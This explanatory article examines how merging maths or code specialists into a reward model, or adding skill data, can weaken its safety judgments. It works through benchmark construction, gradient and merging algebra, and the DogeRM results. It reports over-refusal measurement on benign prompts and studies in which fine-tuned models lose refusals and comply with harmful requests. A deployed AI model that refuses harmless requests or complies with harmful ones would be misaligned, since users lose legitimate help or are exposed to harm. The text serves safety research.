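# How adding reasoning or domain skill to a reward model affects its safety judgments

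## Reward models and how their safety judgments are tested

A reward model is a language model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number instead of writing text. Developers use these scores to train the policy, a second language model that writes the answers users see, or to filter its answers. If the reward model scores a harmful answer above a refusal, training pushes the policy towards the harmful answer.

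Many reward models are weak at mathematics and code, where one wrong step can make an otherwise plausible answer wrong. Developers have tried to fix this by averaging in the weights of a specialist model, or by adding mathematics, code or other domain data to the training data. Some studies report that the resulting reward models are worse at judging refusals and harmful answers. Researchers have not settled how common or how large this loss is. Few experiments have measured it directly on reward models, and much of the argument for it comes from work on language models that generate text.

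### From preference pairs to scores

To build a reward model, developers take an existing language model and replace the output layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that has one output, called the scalar head. In the standard design, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in code, the model reads the prompt and the answer together, and the head turns the internal vector at the last token into one number. If that vector has 4,096 entries, the head has 4,097 weights, while the body of the model has billions. The same body processes everything that affects the score, whether it concerns algebra, explosives or tone, and the head reduces it all to that one number.

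The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks one as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). For each pair, training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score. The formula comes from the 1952 Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

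For a prompt that asks for a way past a bank's security system, the chosen answer might be a refusal and the rejected answer a plan. If an untrained reward model scores the refusal 0.4 and the plan 1.2, the difference is −0.8, so the model assigns the refusal a 31% chance of being the better answer, and the loss is 1.17. Training then changes the weights to raise the difference. If the two scores were swapped, the difference would be +0.8, the probability 69% and the loss 0.37. At a difference of 3, the loss is only 0.05, and the pair has almost no further effect on the weights.

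This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so a raw score of 1.2 does not mean that an answer is safe. The loss also has no separate term for safety, so it is computed the same way for a pair about a bank robbery as for a pair about an integral.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without changing the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the reward model mistakenly prefers harmful answers, the policy can learn that preference during reinforcement learning, whereas in best-of-N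 sampling the mistake matters only when one of the N candidates is harmful.

Benchmark scores predict success in best-of-N much better than in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark averages and the quality of the answers they picked. None of the seven task sets in that experiment concerned safety. In reinforcement learning with PPO, nine reward models that shared the policy's origin and training prompts had benchmark averages between 49.8 and 68.7, but the resulting policies all scored about 60. Three reward models built on a different base had higher benchmark averages, 69.4 to 72.9, but produced worse policies, which scored 54.5 to 56.4.

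### Two ways to add a skill

The more obvious way to make a reward model better at mathematics is to add mathematical preference pairs, in which the chosen answer reaches the right result and the rejected one does not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that training on such pairs still yields an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. This differs from an "outcome reward model", which predicts at every token whether the answer will be correct. Adding mathematics pairs leaves the safety pairs in place but reduces their share of the data. If 10,000 of 80,000 pairs concern safety, adding 40,000 mathematics pairs lowers the safety share from 12.5% to 8.3%.

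Merging needs no new preference data and no further training. Its basic quantity is the task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before training on a task:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before).

Suppose a reward model and a mathematics specialist both descend from the same base model, with weights θ₀. A weighted average gives the specialist a share λ, the merging weight, and the reward model the remaining 1 − λ. In terms of task vectors the result is

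θ(merged) = θ₀ + (1 − λ) · τ(reward) + λ · τ(specialist).

Averaging thus adds part of the specialist's training and removes part of the reward model's. For example, if a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.10 in the reward model and 0.80 in the specialist, then with λ = 0.25 the merged weight is 1.025. Preference training had raised the weight by 0.10, and only 0.025 of that increase remains. Scaling down the reward model's change accounts for a third of the loss, and the specialist's change in the opposite direction accounts for the rest. The specialist has no scalar head, so the merged model applies the reward model's head to a body whose weights have changed.

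### What the safety benchmarks contain

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used test of this kind, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher by any margin. Chance accuracy is 50%. The safety part has 740 pairs.

| Part of RewardBench safety | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
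|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, dangerous | 100 | Refusal | Dangerous content |
| Refusals, offensive | 100 | Refusal | Offensive content |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Harmless answer | Answer flagged as harmful |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Full or partial refusal | Compliance |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Compliance | Full or partial refusal |

XSTest is an older test set for exaggerated caution. Its "should respond" prompts contain alarming words but ask for something innocent, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. They are the only part of the safety section where refusing is wrong.

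The way the team built the pairs limits what a high score means. In the dangerous and offensive sets, every refusal comes from GPT-3.5 and every harmful text comes from Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. A reward model could therefore get some of these pairs right by recognizing which model wrote each text rather than by judging safety. The XSTest answers come from a wider range of models. The team left out 46 of the 200 "should refuse" prompts because none of its models complied with them, which probably removed some of the most plainly harmful requests.

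*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate content from style. In its example about Schrödinger's cat, a correct answer scored 4.48, a near copy with one wrong word scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. To expose this style bias, the benchmark includes three versions of every answer: short, long, and long with formatting. Comparing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Chance level is again 50%.

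The safety part of RM-Bench has 157 "should respond" prompts and 284 "should refuse" prompts. Style also affects these results considerably. On harmless prompts, the released model internlm2-7b-reward scored the helpful answer above the refusal 95% of the time when style favoured the helpful answer, and 49% when style favoured the refusal. A merge or data change that alters how strongly a reward model favours long answers could therefore move its RM-Bench safety score even if its scoring of harmful content stays the same.

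RM-Bench also provides some evidence on whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict the performance of a policy trained with it. Across four reward models and the policies trained with them, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench accuracy and the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tests. For RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51). Both results are weak evidence because so few models were tested.

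RewardBench 2 replaces its predecessor's pairs of answers with sets of four, only one of them right, which lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%. (The exception is Ties, one of its six domains, which covers questions with many right answers and has its own scoring rule.) A score of 70% is therefore further above chance on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. The safety domain has 450 prompts drawn from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. For each prompt, Malik and colleagues combined one answer that does not comply with three that do. They describe the domain as a test of both complying and refusing correctly, but complying is never the right choice in these sets.

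### Refusal preference and harm discrimination

Refusal preference is a reward model's tendency to score refusals above answers that comply. Harm discrimination is its ability to score the refusal higher when a request is harmful and the helpful answer higher when a similar-looking request is harmless. A reward model can have a strong refusal preference and no harm discrimination.

A reward model that always scores the refusal higher, whatever the prompt, gets all 154 "should refuse" pairs in XSTest right and all 250 "should respond" pairs wrong. The average of its accuracies on the two groups is 50%, the same as random guessing, even though its choices are completely consistent. A model that always prefers compliance also averages 50%, with the two accuracies reversed.

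Less extreme cases are easier to follow using the margin, which is the refusal's score minus the compliant answer's score. Suppose the margin is +1.5 for a request to make a bomb and −0.5 for the video-game question, so the model judges both correctly. If a change in the weights adds 1.0 to the score of every refusal, the margins become +2.5 and +0.5, and the model wrongly prefers to refuse the video-game question. If the change instead subtracts 2.0, the margins become −0.5 and −2.5, and the model wrongly prefers to help make the bomb. In both cases the margins are still 2.0 apart, so the model distinguishes the requests as well as before, but zero no longer falls between the two margins. As a rough guide, a fall on one half of XSTest with a rise on the other points to a shift in refusal preference, while a fall on both halves suggests that the model has become worse at telling the requests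 apart.

A single safety score cannot make this distinction, and the benchmarks differ in how they treat a one-sided model. Weighted by number of pairs, a model that always prefers refusal would score 66% on RewardBench safety, if the harmless answers in Do-Not-Answer count as refusals. The published averages favour such a model more. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat won 80.5% of the XSTest "should refuse" pairs and only 41.6% of the "should respond" pairs. Weighting the five parts of the safety section by their listed sizes gives it 71.2%, but Lambert and colleagues report 76.3%. Swapping the sizes of the two XSTest sets reproduces their figure for this model and for all eight models they use to illustrate safety behaviour. The scoring therefore seems to have counted the "should refuse" set as 250 pairs and the "should respond" set as 154. RM-Bench avoids this problem, since its published safety scores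 match the plain mean of its two halves.

| Safety score | Random scores | Always prefers refusal | Always prefers compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, by listed pairs | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| RewardBench, by the weights that fit the published averages | 50% | 79% | 21% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 100% | 0% |

A drop in the RewardBench 2 safety score after a merge therefore shows that the reward model more often scores compliance above refusal on requests that should be refused. The score does not measure whether the model has also become better or worse on harmless requests. To show that, a study has to report separate results for the two halves of XSTest or RM-Bench.

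### How an average can rise while safety falls

Developers often choose between reward models by their overall average score, and safety is a small part of it. The RewardBench average gives equal weight to chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and half that weight to a group of older test sets, so safety counts for 22%. In RewardBench 2, safety is one of six equally weighted domains. A six-point fall in safety lowers that average by one point, and a slightly larger gain in any other domain more than offsets it.

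Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two collections of preference data, the Skywork mixture (about 80,000 pairs) and the Tulu mixture (about 270,000 pairs). The table compares their best model trained on Skywork alone with their best model trained on both.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Skywork only | Skywork and Tulu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 60.6 | 74.7 | +14.1 |
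| Precise instruction following | 31.9 | 44.4 | +12.5 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 83.6 | 79.8 | −3.8 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 83.4 | 81.4 | −2.0 |
| Ties | 56.0 | 87.6 | +31.6 |
| Average | 64.5 | 73.3 | +8.8 |

The reward model looks much better if you read only the bottom row, but more than half of the gain comes from Ties, which has 102 prompts, compared with 450 for safety.

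This is weak evidence that added skill damages safety judgments. The Tulu mixture is general preference data, and the mathematics score did not change. Each column shows the best of several runs with different settings, so the two models may differ in more than their data. When Tulu was added to Skywork, the safety score fell by 2.4 to 4.4 points in four of the experiment's five smaller base models and rose by 1.8 in the fifth. The score rose in all five when Skywork was added to Tulu. The Skywork data seem to be particularly good for this safety test, and the larger Tulu mixture may dilute them.

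Average scores can also obscure safety losses in prompted judges, which are ordinary language models instructed to pick the best answer. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave one such judge, Qwen3-4B, a list of criteria that a stronger model had written for each question. Its RewardBench average rose from 80.4 to 82.3, while its safety score fell from 84.5 to 82.6. On RewardBench 2, its safety score fell by 20 points, from 71.3 to 51.3, but its average over five domains fell only from 55.8 to 54.4 because mathematics and instruction following improved. The judge's weights did not change, so interference between skills in shared weights cannot explain the safety loss.

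## When two skills conflict in shared parameters

When training does change a reward model's weights, a step that improves how the model scores answers about integrals also changes weights it uses to score answers about explosives. This can make its safety judgments better or worse, or have little effect on them.

### One step on the reasoning loss

Let L_s be the loss on the safety pairs and L_r the loss on the reasoning pairs. Their gradients, g_s and g_r, point in the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A gradient step of size η on the reasoning loss moves the weights by −η g_r. To first order, this changes the safety loss by

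change in L_s ≈ −η g_s · g_r.

If the inner product of the safety and reasoning gradients is positive, reasoning training improves safety as a side effect. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and reasoning training raises the safety loss. For example, a model with only two weights might have a safety gradient g_s = (2, 1), a reasoning gradient g_r = (−2, 2) and a learning rate η = 0.1. The inner product is 2·(−2) + 1·2 = −2, so one reasoning training step raises the safety loss by 0.2. The step raises the first weight by 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the safety loss, and lowers the second weight by 0.2, which subtracts 0.2.

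That step used no safety data. If the model trains on the sum of the two losses, the gradient is g_s + g_r = (0, 3), and a step of the same size lowers the safety loss by 0.3 and the reasoning loss by 0.6. Training on each task alone would lower its loss by more (0.5 for safety and 0.8 for reasoning), so the conflict slows progress on both tasks without reversing it. If a share p of the training pairs concerns safety, the average gradient is p·g_s + (1 − p)·g_r, and the safety loss changes by −η(7p − 2). In this example, the safety loss still rises if fewer than two sevenths of the pairs (about 29%) concern safety. The rise may not last, because g_s usually grows as the model gets worse at the safety pairs.

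Under the Bradley–Terry loss, safety pairs with wide margins produce only small gradients, so they do little to stop training on mathematics from shrinking those margins. A margin can fall from 3 to 2 while the loss rises only from 0.05 to 0.13 and the accuracy stays the same. A developer who tracks only safety accuracy would not see the decline until margins start to cross zero.

### Harm where the safety gradient is zero

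The next term of the expansion is

(η²/2) g_rᵀ H_s g_r,

where H_s is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss and measures its curvature. At a minimum of the safety loss g_s is zero, so the first-order term vanishes, but moving in any curved direction still raises the loss. Suppose the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The same reasoning step, which moves the weights by (0.2, −0.2), then raises the safety loss by ½(10·0.04 + 1·0.04) = 0.22, about as much as the first-order conflict did. With a curvature of 1 in both directions the rise is only 0.04. A second identical step quadruples the damage, since it grows with the square of the distance.

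In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) build on this term to explain why language models lose their refusals after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. They assume that the original model is at an optimum for safety and that safety depends sharply on only a few directions in weight space. They argue that fine-tuning still affects safety because the fine-tuning loss has its own curvature, so its gradient turns as the weights move. Without this turning, an update for an unrelated task would probably do little harm, since it should be almost perpendicular to a few directions among billions.

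An example with two weights, x and y, shows how the training path can bend towards directions that affect safety. Suppose the reasoning loss is −y + xy and the safety loss grows as x². At the origin the reasoning gradient is (0, −1), so the first step doesn't change x. Once y reaches 0.1, the gradient is about (0.1, −1), which pushes x down. After a short training time t, y is about t and x is about −t²/2. The safety loss therefore grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for early training, provided the curvature steers the path towards the sensitive directions. If the first gradient already overlaps with those directions, damage begins at once and grows as t².

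Their experiments support only parts of this account. In two small language models, they found that safety-related curvature is concentrated in a few directions. A score measuring how much an update overlaps with those directions separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones under full fine-tuning, but not clearly under LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. They did not compute the bending term, which takes too much compute at this scale, so the t⁴ growth is proved only for an idealised model, and nobody has yet observed it in a real one. They also did not test reward models.

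### Why opposed gradients are often harmless

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflicting gradients do no harm by themselves, because a small step along the average gradient still lowers the combined loss. They expect harm when the gradients also differ in magnitude and the loss is highly curved. The larger gradient then sets the direction of the step. Because the loss curves upwards in that direction, the task with the larger gradient improves less than its gradient predicts, and the other task worsens more.

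They measure how alike two gradients are in length by

Φ = 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²),

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. In the two-weight example above, the cosine of the angle between the gradients is −0.32 and Φ is 0.97, so the gradients conflict but are almost equally long. Yu and colleagues prove that removing the opposed components yields a combined loss at least as low after one step if the cosine is no greater than −Φ, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. At a cosine of −0.32, the condition on the cosine requires one gradient to be about six times as long as the other. The theorem concerns the sum of the losses, so it guarantees nothing for safety alone.

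As explained above, a reward model that has already learned its safety pairs has a short safety gradient. Mathematics pairs added late in training could therefore easily meet the condition on gradient lengths. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues studied image tasks and reinforcement learning, not reward models.

### What averaging does to the weights

Merging involves no gradient steps, but the geometry is similar. A weighted average keeps a share 1 − λ of the reward model's task vector and adds a share λ of the specialist's. At λ = 0.35 the reward model's own learning is therefore scaled to 65%, even if the two task vectors are orthogonal. The specialist's vector then adds to this or takes more away. If it is k times as long as the reward model's vector and the cosine between the two is c, the share of the reward model's learning that survives along its original direction is

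(1 − λ) + λ k c.

The specialist also moves the weights sideways, at right angles to anything the reward model learned.

| Length of the specialist's vector (k) | Cosine (c) | Reward model's learning that remains | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65% | 35% |
| 1 | −0.3 | 55% | 33% |
| 5 | 0 | 65% | 175% |
| 5 | −0.3 | 13% | 167% |

All percentages are relative to the length of the reward model's task vector, at λ = 0.35. When the specialist's task vector is long, even a modest angle between the two vectors does a lot of damage. Even at a cosine of zero, the merged model moves almost three times as far in the specialist's direction as in the reward model's own, and the safety loss then depends on its own curvature along that path.

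A low cosine between two task vectors, measured over all weights, does not guarantee that the skills won't conflict. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two specialists on easier and harder tasks from one benchmark for digital agents and found cosines of only 0.06 to 0.10 between their task vectors. The merged models did about as well as a model trained on both sets of tasks, but with 168 test tasks and success rates between 12% and 16%, the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference. McClendon also notes earlier work in which task vectors had a small overall cosine but overlapped strongly in the few directions that matter most.

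### Four routes to lost safety

The algebra suggests four ways a reward model could lose safety judgments. Each would produce different results, and more than one can happen at once.

| Route | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | The two tasks need opposite changes to the same weights | Specialists with more negative cosines do more damage, and removing the opposed component restores safety |
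| Dilution | Averaging shrinks what preference training added | Merging in the plain base model at the same λ does similar damage, and other learned preferences weaken too |
| Dominance | The longer task vector or gradient decides the direction | Damage grows with the length of the specialist's vector, even at a cosine of zero |
| Scarcity | The training data contain too few safety pairs to correct the drift | More reasoning data hurts even without a conflict, and a few added safety pairs repair much of the damage |

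A simple merge can test whether dilution explains the drop in safety. Averaging a reward model with its own base model gives θ₀ + (1 − λ) · τ(reward), which dilutes the reward training without adding any mathematics. If safety falls as far in this merge as in one with a mathematics specialist, the added mathematics did not cause the drop.

Dilution should flip the rankings of pairs with narrow margins first. Suppose that, with the same scalar head, a safety pair has a margin of −1.5 on the base model's weights and +0.5 on the reward model's. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, keeping 65% of the change would leave a margin of −1.5 + 0.65·2.0 = −0.2, and the ranking would flip. A pair that also started at −1.5 but reached +3 on the reward model would keep a margin of about 1.4. Real scores are not linear in the weights, so this is only a rough guide.

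*Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moved a specialist language model's weights either towards its merge with another specialist or the same distance in a random direction. The random movement did little harm, but moving towards the merge clearly hurt specialists that had learned from fixed example answers. The direction of a change therefore matters as well as its size. However, the test doesn't separate opposition from dilution, because moving towards the merge also undoes part of the first specialist's own learning.

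*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative results on opposition and scarcity. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of which had received extra safety training, on 100 ordinary instruction examples. The models complied with at most 6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 63% to 83% after fine-tuning on random examples. When Guo and colleagues instead picked examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, compliance was still 53% to 55% with one ranking method and 62% to 71% with another. With the second method, one version complied more often after training on low-conflict examples than on random ones (71% against 63%). Gradient conflict thus seems to make the loss of refusals worse, but the models lost most of their refusals even with low-conflict examples.

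Ten safety examples were then enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 instruction examples. This fits the scarcity explanation well, since the fine-tuning data contained no safety examples. But a model that refuses everything would also score 0%, so the result shows that the tendency to refuse returned, not that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues find that the model's internal recognition of harm is intact and trace the failure to the last layers, which turn that recognition into words. A reward model has a scalar head there instead, and it is unknown whether it has the same weakness.

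An example from materials science illustrates scarcity more clearly. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes a network trained to predict both the hardness and the electrical resistivity of alloys. As the resistivity data grew from 1,000 to 25,000 samples, the fit for hardness (R²) rose from 0.83 to 0.87, then fell to 0.76. The average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002, so the tasks hardly opposed each other. This is an analogy and can't be used to estimate how many safety pairs a reward model needs.

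*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often fall well short of models trained on only one. The paper attributes this to interference, but several of the routes could produce the same gap in final accuracy.

### Avoidable and unavoidable conflicts

Some labels conflict in a way that no reward model can resolve. For example, a cybersecurity dataset might mark working attack code as the chosen answer, while a safety dataset marks a refusal of the same request as chosen. If nothing in the prompt tells the two cases apart, the model must give both pairs the same margin, meaning the refusal's reward minus the attack code's. The margin that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favour refusal. If q is 30%, the margin is −0.85 and the model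 prefers the attack code every time. More parameters or a better optimiser would not help, so the developer has to change the labels or add information to the prompt, such as who is asking.

Most mathematics pairs are not like this. A request to solve an integral is easy to tell apart from a request for bomb instructions, and the two conflict only if the model relies on a feature that both share. For example, a reward model whose only feature is how detailed an answer is cannot rank both kinds of pair correctly, because the better answer is the detailed one in mathematics pairs and the short refusal in safety pairs. A second feature, equal to 1 when an answer complies with a harmful request, resolves the conflict. With a weight of +1 on detail and −2 on harmful compliance, the model ranks both pairs correctly. The detailed proof scores 1 and the incomplete one 0, while the refusal scores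 0 and the detailed harmful answer −1.

In this small model, the sign of the gradients' inner product can also be misleading. The mathematics gradient pushes the weight on detail up and the safety gradient pushes it down, so their inner product is negative throughout training. Yet if both weights start at zero and training uses small steps and equal numbers of both kinds of pair, neither loss rises and both losses end up near zero. By contrast, training on mathematics alone from weights of +1 and −2 raises only the weight on detail, and once that weight reaches 2, the refusal no longer scores higher than the response it is paired with.

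Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *MCPDisCo* for language models that learn to reason and use tools. They write that a negative inner product indicates local interference but does not by itself show that the two behaviours move in opposite directions during training. They describe such trade-offs as a failure of joint learning, not an incompatibility between the two skills.

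In experiments on older and smaller networks, gradient conflict has not reliably predicted worse results on new data. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) compared networks that learned one task with networks that learned several, using image and text tasks. More gradient conflict was associated with worse optimisation, but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new data. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that an auxiliary task sometimes did more harm when its gradient agreed with the main task's. They suggest that a conflicting gradient can limit overfitting, much as a penalty on large weights does.

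Jiang and colleagues also offer a practical test of whether a conflict is avoidable. They call the harm weak if some weighting of the auxiliary task removes it, and strong if every positive weight leaves the main task worse off than training on it alone. To apply this test to a reward model, researchers could train it with several shares of mathematics data and check whether safety falls at all of them. Even strong harm may be avoidable, unlike the conflict in the attack-code example, because a larger model or a separate module might still distinguish the inputs.

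### Interference between objectives in reinforcement learning

Several studies from 2026 examine the problem in policies, where training combines several rewards into one score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use the term cross-objective interference for training that improves some objectives while others get worse. For a small update of size η they derive

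change in objective m ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s),

where r_m is the reward for that objective, s is the combined score, and the covariance runs over answers that the policy itself writes to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on it.

Suppose a policy writes a correct answer half the time and a short wrong one otherwise. The correctness score is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The combined score also rewards brevity, and is 0.5 for the correct answer and 0.8 for the wrong one. The covariance between the two scores is 0.5 · 0.5 · 1 · (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.075. With η = 1, ten updates raise the probability of the wrong answer from 50% to 95%, while the average combined score goes up.

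Lu and Jiang trained small language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using ten methods of combining the rewards. By their criterion, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models, while a Qwen3 model showed interference in only one of its ten runs. On one of the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy ended at 0.535 after training for accuracy alone, but at 0.359 after training for all three objectives with fixed weights. Interference also occurred when the objectives' gradients did not strongly conflict.

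The covariance law explains these results only in part. It held for helpfulness in a separate instruction-following test, where the covariance was negative for 42% of prompts and helpfulness declined. But accuracy in mathematics fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy. Raising the weight on accuracy reduced the fall, which suggests the easier objectives were dominating.

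If s is the reward model's score, the law describes how a flawed reward model affects a policy. The policy becomes less inclined to refuse only if refusals score lower than the other answers it writes. If the policy refuses every time, the covariance is zero and the reward model's mistake has no first-order effect. The law does not describe how reward models themselves are trained, because they do not write answers.

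Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, found interference between skills whose gradients were nearly orthogonal. They compared six variants of a language model that had learned reasoning, tool use, both or neither, including hybrids in which one model wrote the reasoning and another the tool calls. For each question, they solved for an interaction between the two skills, which was mostly negative when the skills shared weights. Their formula has six unknowns, so the six variants leave no data to test whether it fits. They attribute the loss to updates that compromise between the two gradient directions. If the gradients are orthogonal and equally long, and the step length is fixed, each skill gains 71% of what it would gain alone. To first order, both skills therefore learn more slowly, but neither gets worse.

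### Why supervised training conflicts more than reinforcement learning

How a specialist model learned its skill may affect how much it disturbs a reward model. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code, one after another. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers, lowered its scores by a relative average of 23%, while reinforcement learning raised them by 25%. Most of the decline under supervised fine-tuning came from logic, which fell from 31% to 9%, while code fell only from 15.0% to 14.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of all four tasks improved every score, so the damage depended on training in separate stages.

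Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how reinforcement learning weights a model's answers. In the algorithm they used, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer is weighted by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The weights sum to zero, so whatever the answers' gradients have in common cancels out. Only the differences between answers remain, and these are small because one model wrote them all. The upper limit on the inner product between two tasks therefore depends on the variation within a group, whereas in supervised training it depends on the full size of the gradients. A smaller upper limit does not show that the directions are orthogonal, since short vectors have small inner products at any angle, but the cosines they measured were also much smaller after reinforcement learning.

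Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in merging. They add that reinforcement learning makes smaller updates as rewards stop varying. Across five tasks, when two specialists were merged by plain averaging, supervised models lost 22% of their performance and reinforcement-learned models lost 17%. With TIES, a merging method that keeps only the larger of two entries with opposite signs, the losses were 19% and 7%. Plain averaging halves both task vectors regardless of how the models were trained, so dilution may account for much of the loss in the reinforcement-learned models. If so, choosing a specialist trained by reinforcement learning would help less in a plain weighted average with a reward model than the TIES figures suggest.

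Reward-model training falls between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Like supervised fine-tuning, it uses answers from a fixed dataset, often written by many different models. But the Bradley–Terry gradient for a pair is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' scores, so anything the two have in common cancels, as it does within a group of sampled answers in reinforcement learning. The gradient also shrinks once the model has learned a pair. Both properties should reduce interference compared with imitating fixed answers. However, a refusal and a detailed harmful answer have little in common, so the gradient for safety pairs may still be large after this cancellation. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues measured this on reward models.

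## Merging maths and code models into a reward model

In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged models fine-tuned for mathematics and code into a reward model and measured its safety score before and after. Preference pairs for mathematics and code are expensive because experts have to label them, while anyone can download a fine-tuned model for free. The merged reward models ranked mathematical solutions much better than the original but scored slightly lower on RewardBench safety, a loss that Lin and colleagues discuss only in an appendix.

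### How the merge works

Lin and colleagues apply the weighted average described earlier to the transformer layers, which hold most of the weights, and to the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. If only one model's vocabulary contains a token, the merged model uses that model's embedding for it. The merged model keeps the reward model's scalar head unchanged.

The only number left to choose is λ, which a developer can do by building several merges and comparing them on a small set of validation pairs. Lin and colleagues tried every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on RewardBench and present their main results at 0.35. If they picked 0.35 from that sweep, the gains are slightly inflated, because they used the same pairs to choose λ and to test the merged model.

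Lin and colleagues built their reward model by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 instruction examples and then training it for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with answers from many language models and ratings by GPT-4. The prompts come from general chat, instruction and question-answering datasets, none of which is dedicated to safety. Two of the specialist models, MetaMath-7B and MAmmoTH-7B, are public mathematics models. Lin and colleagues trained the third, a code model, themselves. All three were trained with supervised fine-tuning, which interfered with other skills more than reinforcement learning did in the language-model studies described above.

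### Results at a merging weight of 0.35

| RewardBench section | Pairs | Before merging | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 456 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 740 | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| Code | 984 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics | 447 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| Average | | 65.4 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 65.9 |

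The last row is a calculation from the published scores. It gives equal weight to chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, where reasoning is the mean of code and mathematics, and it omits RewardBench's older test sets, which Lin and colleagues did not use. All three merges raise the average, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. A developer who went by the average would pick the MAmmoTH merge, which gains 17 points in mathematics and loses 0.8 in safety and 2.9 in hard chat. (Hard chat consists mostly of trick questions, in which the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't do what the prompt asked.)

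The gain in mathematics looks smaller on other tests. When the merged models chose among 16 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by about 5 points. With the code model, the gain on a set of simple Python problems was 1.4 points. On Auto-J, a second benchmark of answer pairs, both mathematics merges raised the mathematics score from 84.4 to 87.5, equivalent to one more correct pair out of 32. Each mathematics pair in RewardBench contains a correct reference solution and a wrong one written by a language model, so a reward model can score higher there by recognising the style of reference solutions. MetaMath's training data was derived from two standard problem sets with such solutions, which may explain part of its gain.

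MetaMath, a mathematics model, improved code accuracy more than the code specialist did, and all three merges ended within two points of each other, so programming knowledge is unlikely to fully explain the improvement. Lin and colleagues don't report a merge with plain LLaMA-2-7B, the control for dilution suggested earlier, so their results can't distinguish a conflict between mathematics and safety from dilution.

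### Sampling error in the safety score

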